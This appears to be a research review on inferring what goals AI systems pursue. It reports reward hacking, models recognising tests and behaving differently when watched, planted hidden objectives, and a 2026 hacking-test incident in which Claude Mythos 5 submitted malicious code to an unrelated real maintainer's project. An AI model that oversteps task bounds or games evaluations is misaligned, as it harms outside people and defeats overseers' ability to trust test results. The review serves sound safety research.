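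Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions. They tested models of up to eight billion parameters. When the true reward measured helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's about 73% of the time. A larger model barely improved on a smaller one.

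The spread of the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text lay from the training data, which Bou and colleagues take as a sign that the method flags unfamiliar text reliably. However, the method largely guarantees this result. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, so its variance is

Var(R) = Σ σᵢ² φᵢ², summing over the features i

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ² is the uncertainty about its weight. Text with unusually large feature values gets a larger variance regardless of the model's goals.

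A more revealing test used the inferred reward to retrain the original model. Bou and colleagues fitted the reward in five rounds, adding new data each time. Training on the first round's reward led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The retrained model's answers avoided toxic words but were often repetitive, off topic or cut short. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. A reward function can therefore be good enough to sort existing answers but fail when a model is trained to maximise it.

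In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus the fitting on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that their method was better than earlier IRL methods at recovering the objective of a model trained to be less toxic.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover five known reward models from versions of Llama-2-7B trained on them. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and fitted a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 84–88% of pairs. The researchers then trained new copies of the original model on the inferred rewards. A judge model preferred the copies' answers to the trained models' answers in 46–49% of comparisons, which is close to even.

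A method that trained the copy directly on the two models' answers, without a separate reward, did slightly better. But Beigi and colleagues wanted the reward so they could break it into features and find those linked to reward hacking, such as padding or needless refusals. This takes about 100 to 500 examples of the cheating, so, as they acknowledge, their method is less useful against kinds of cheating that nobody has anticipated.

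The models made all these choices themselves, whereas people controlled the robot arms remotely in the recordings. But the studies fit one reward function to single answers, and an AI agent may make hundreds of linked decisions in a task.

### Does the system have goals at all?

An inferred reward function is misleading if the system is not pursuing anything. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this as a problem of Bayesian inference. In their terms, we describe an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve, and a *device* by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. They average the probability of a record over many possible agents to get M_g, and over many possible devices to get M_d. Starting from even odds,

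P(agent | record) = M_g(record) / [M_g(record) + M_d(record)]

Suppose that a small robot enters the mice's labyrinth, which has three options at each junction, and takes the six correct turns to one of the 64 dead ends. Suppose also that the robot was equally likely at first to be an agent or a device. An agent aims for one of the dead ends and takes the best option 90% of the time. A device has a 50% chance of turning at random and a 50% chance of following one of 64 fixed lists of turns, each to a different dead end, also with 90% reliability. The run has a probability of about 0.0083 if the robot is an agent and 0.0048 if it is a device, so the probability that it is an agent is only 63%.

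The researchers then start the robot at a different place six junctions from the same dead end, so that every correct turn is different from before. If it goes straight to that dead end again, the probability that it is an agent rises above 99.9%, because a fixed list of turns would have taken it elsewhere.

This conclusion depends on which devices we consider, because a device with a separate list of turns for each starting point would explain both runs as well as an agent does. The same doubt arises with language models, which may reproduce patterns from text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals.

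MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring goal-directedness*, use maximum causal entropy IRL to measure how well a goal predicts a system's actions compared with random choice. For a single decision with n options, the score is

average of [log π_R(a | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π_R is the policy for reward function R, with its randomness set to best predict the system. A robot that takes the best of three options 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time, scores 0.70 out of a possible 1.10. A robot that chooses at random scores zero.

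If we don't know the goal, we can look for the reward function that scores highest. But if we can assign any reward to any action, every predictable system gets a high score, including one that blindly repeats a routine. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that researchers give it. For example, if a model completes each of three steps 95% of the time when asked to do them separately, it should complete all three about 86% of the time if it fully uses those abilities. A success rate of 60% would suggest that it was not fully pursuing the goal. In the study, most models fell short, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The method distinguishes a lack of effort from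 a lack of ability, but it cannot reveal a goal that nobody assigned.

### The same model at work and under questioning

A security incident in July 2026 provides detailed evidence on whether a goal inferred in one setting predicts behaviour in another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

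Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. An observer who watched only one of the other 34 runs would have seen no such actions.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting this mistake would have stopped the attack. They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it about the attack.

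With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

A false belief about the maintainer cannot easily explain this. The model did not attack less often as the evidence about harm grew, so either its answers did not reflect the beliefs that guided its actions, or it gave little weight to harming real people while working. The explicit instruction had a much larger effect than the evidence about harm, which suggests that the model was at least partly following instructions.

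Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though a human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that training favoured completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

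Six of the seven models in the replays often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, for runs where it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

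| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
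| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe if judged only by this final step. But if GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected to fail, a more capable model with the same goals might attack. Among its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Inferring a goal from inaction therefore requires knowing what the system was able to do.

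The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but they also more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better goals and how much from recognising the test.

Suppose a model attacks in 6% of tests. It might never recognise a test and attack 6% of the time everywhere. Or it might recognise 90% of tests, behave well in those, and attack in 60% of the rest. Repeating the tests can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same results. But in real use, the model would attack 6% of the time under the first explanation and 60% under the second.

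Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked some targets outside the exercise because it took them to be fake.

Counting such statements can miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to translate a language model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. They found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may learn less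 from what such models write.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When researchers weakened an internal signal linked to recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is better evidence about the model's goals than repeating the tests would give, though the change may have affected more than test recognition.

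An AI system's internal activity may reveal some goals directly. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted hidden objectives in language models, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. They looked for internal features that were more active on prompts designed to bring out the objective than on ordinary prompts, and a feature matching the objective ranked first in all six runs. But they already knew which prompts to compare, whereas someone looking for an unknown goal would first have to find prompts that bring it out.

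### One goal or several?

Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to explain with a single goal, because it carried out an attack that it called harmful when asked about it. A switching model could explain this behaviour with one goal for answering questions and another for long tasks. This fits Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion that Mythos 5's training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks. Lindsey similarly says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

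Suppose an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. A single-goal model that ignores task length would predict an average of the two rates, but a model with two goals could match both. If the two-goal model also specified that long tasks trigger the second goal, it would predict a rate of about 60% for a new kind of long task, and developers could act on that prediction.

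A model with a separate goal for every kind of task would fit the same records at least as well, but it would predict nothing about a new kind of task. It could explain any failure there only by adding a goal afterwards. Before the incident, researchers fitting such a model to Mythos 5's answers might have inferred a goal of avoiding harm. After the incident, they could have added a goal of completing hacking exercises regardless of the consequences.

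Researchers could check for this by holding out whole kinds of task instead of individual records. They might fit a model to an agent's work in programming and customer service, settle the rule for which goal is active, and then predict the agent's behaviour in hacking exercises. The 100 scenarios are not enough for this test because they all involve cybersecurity, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other situations.

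Even this check could fail if the system's goal changes when it is being tested. Researchers could then predict its behaviour accurately in every new test and still be wrong about what it would do in real use.
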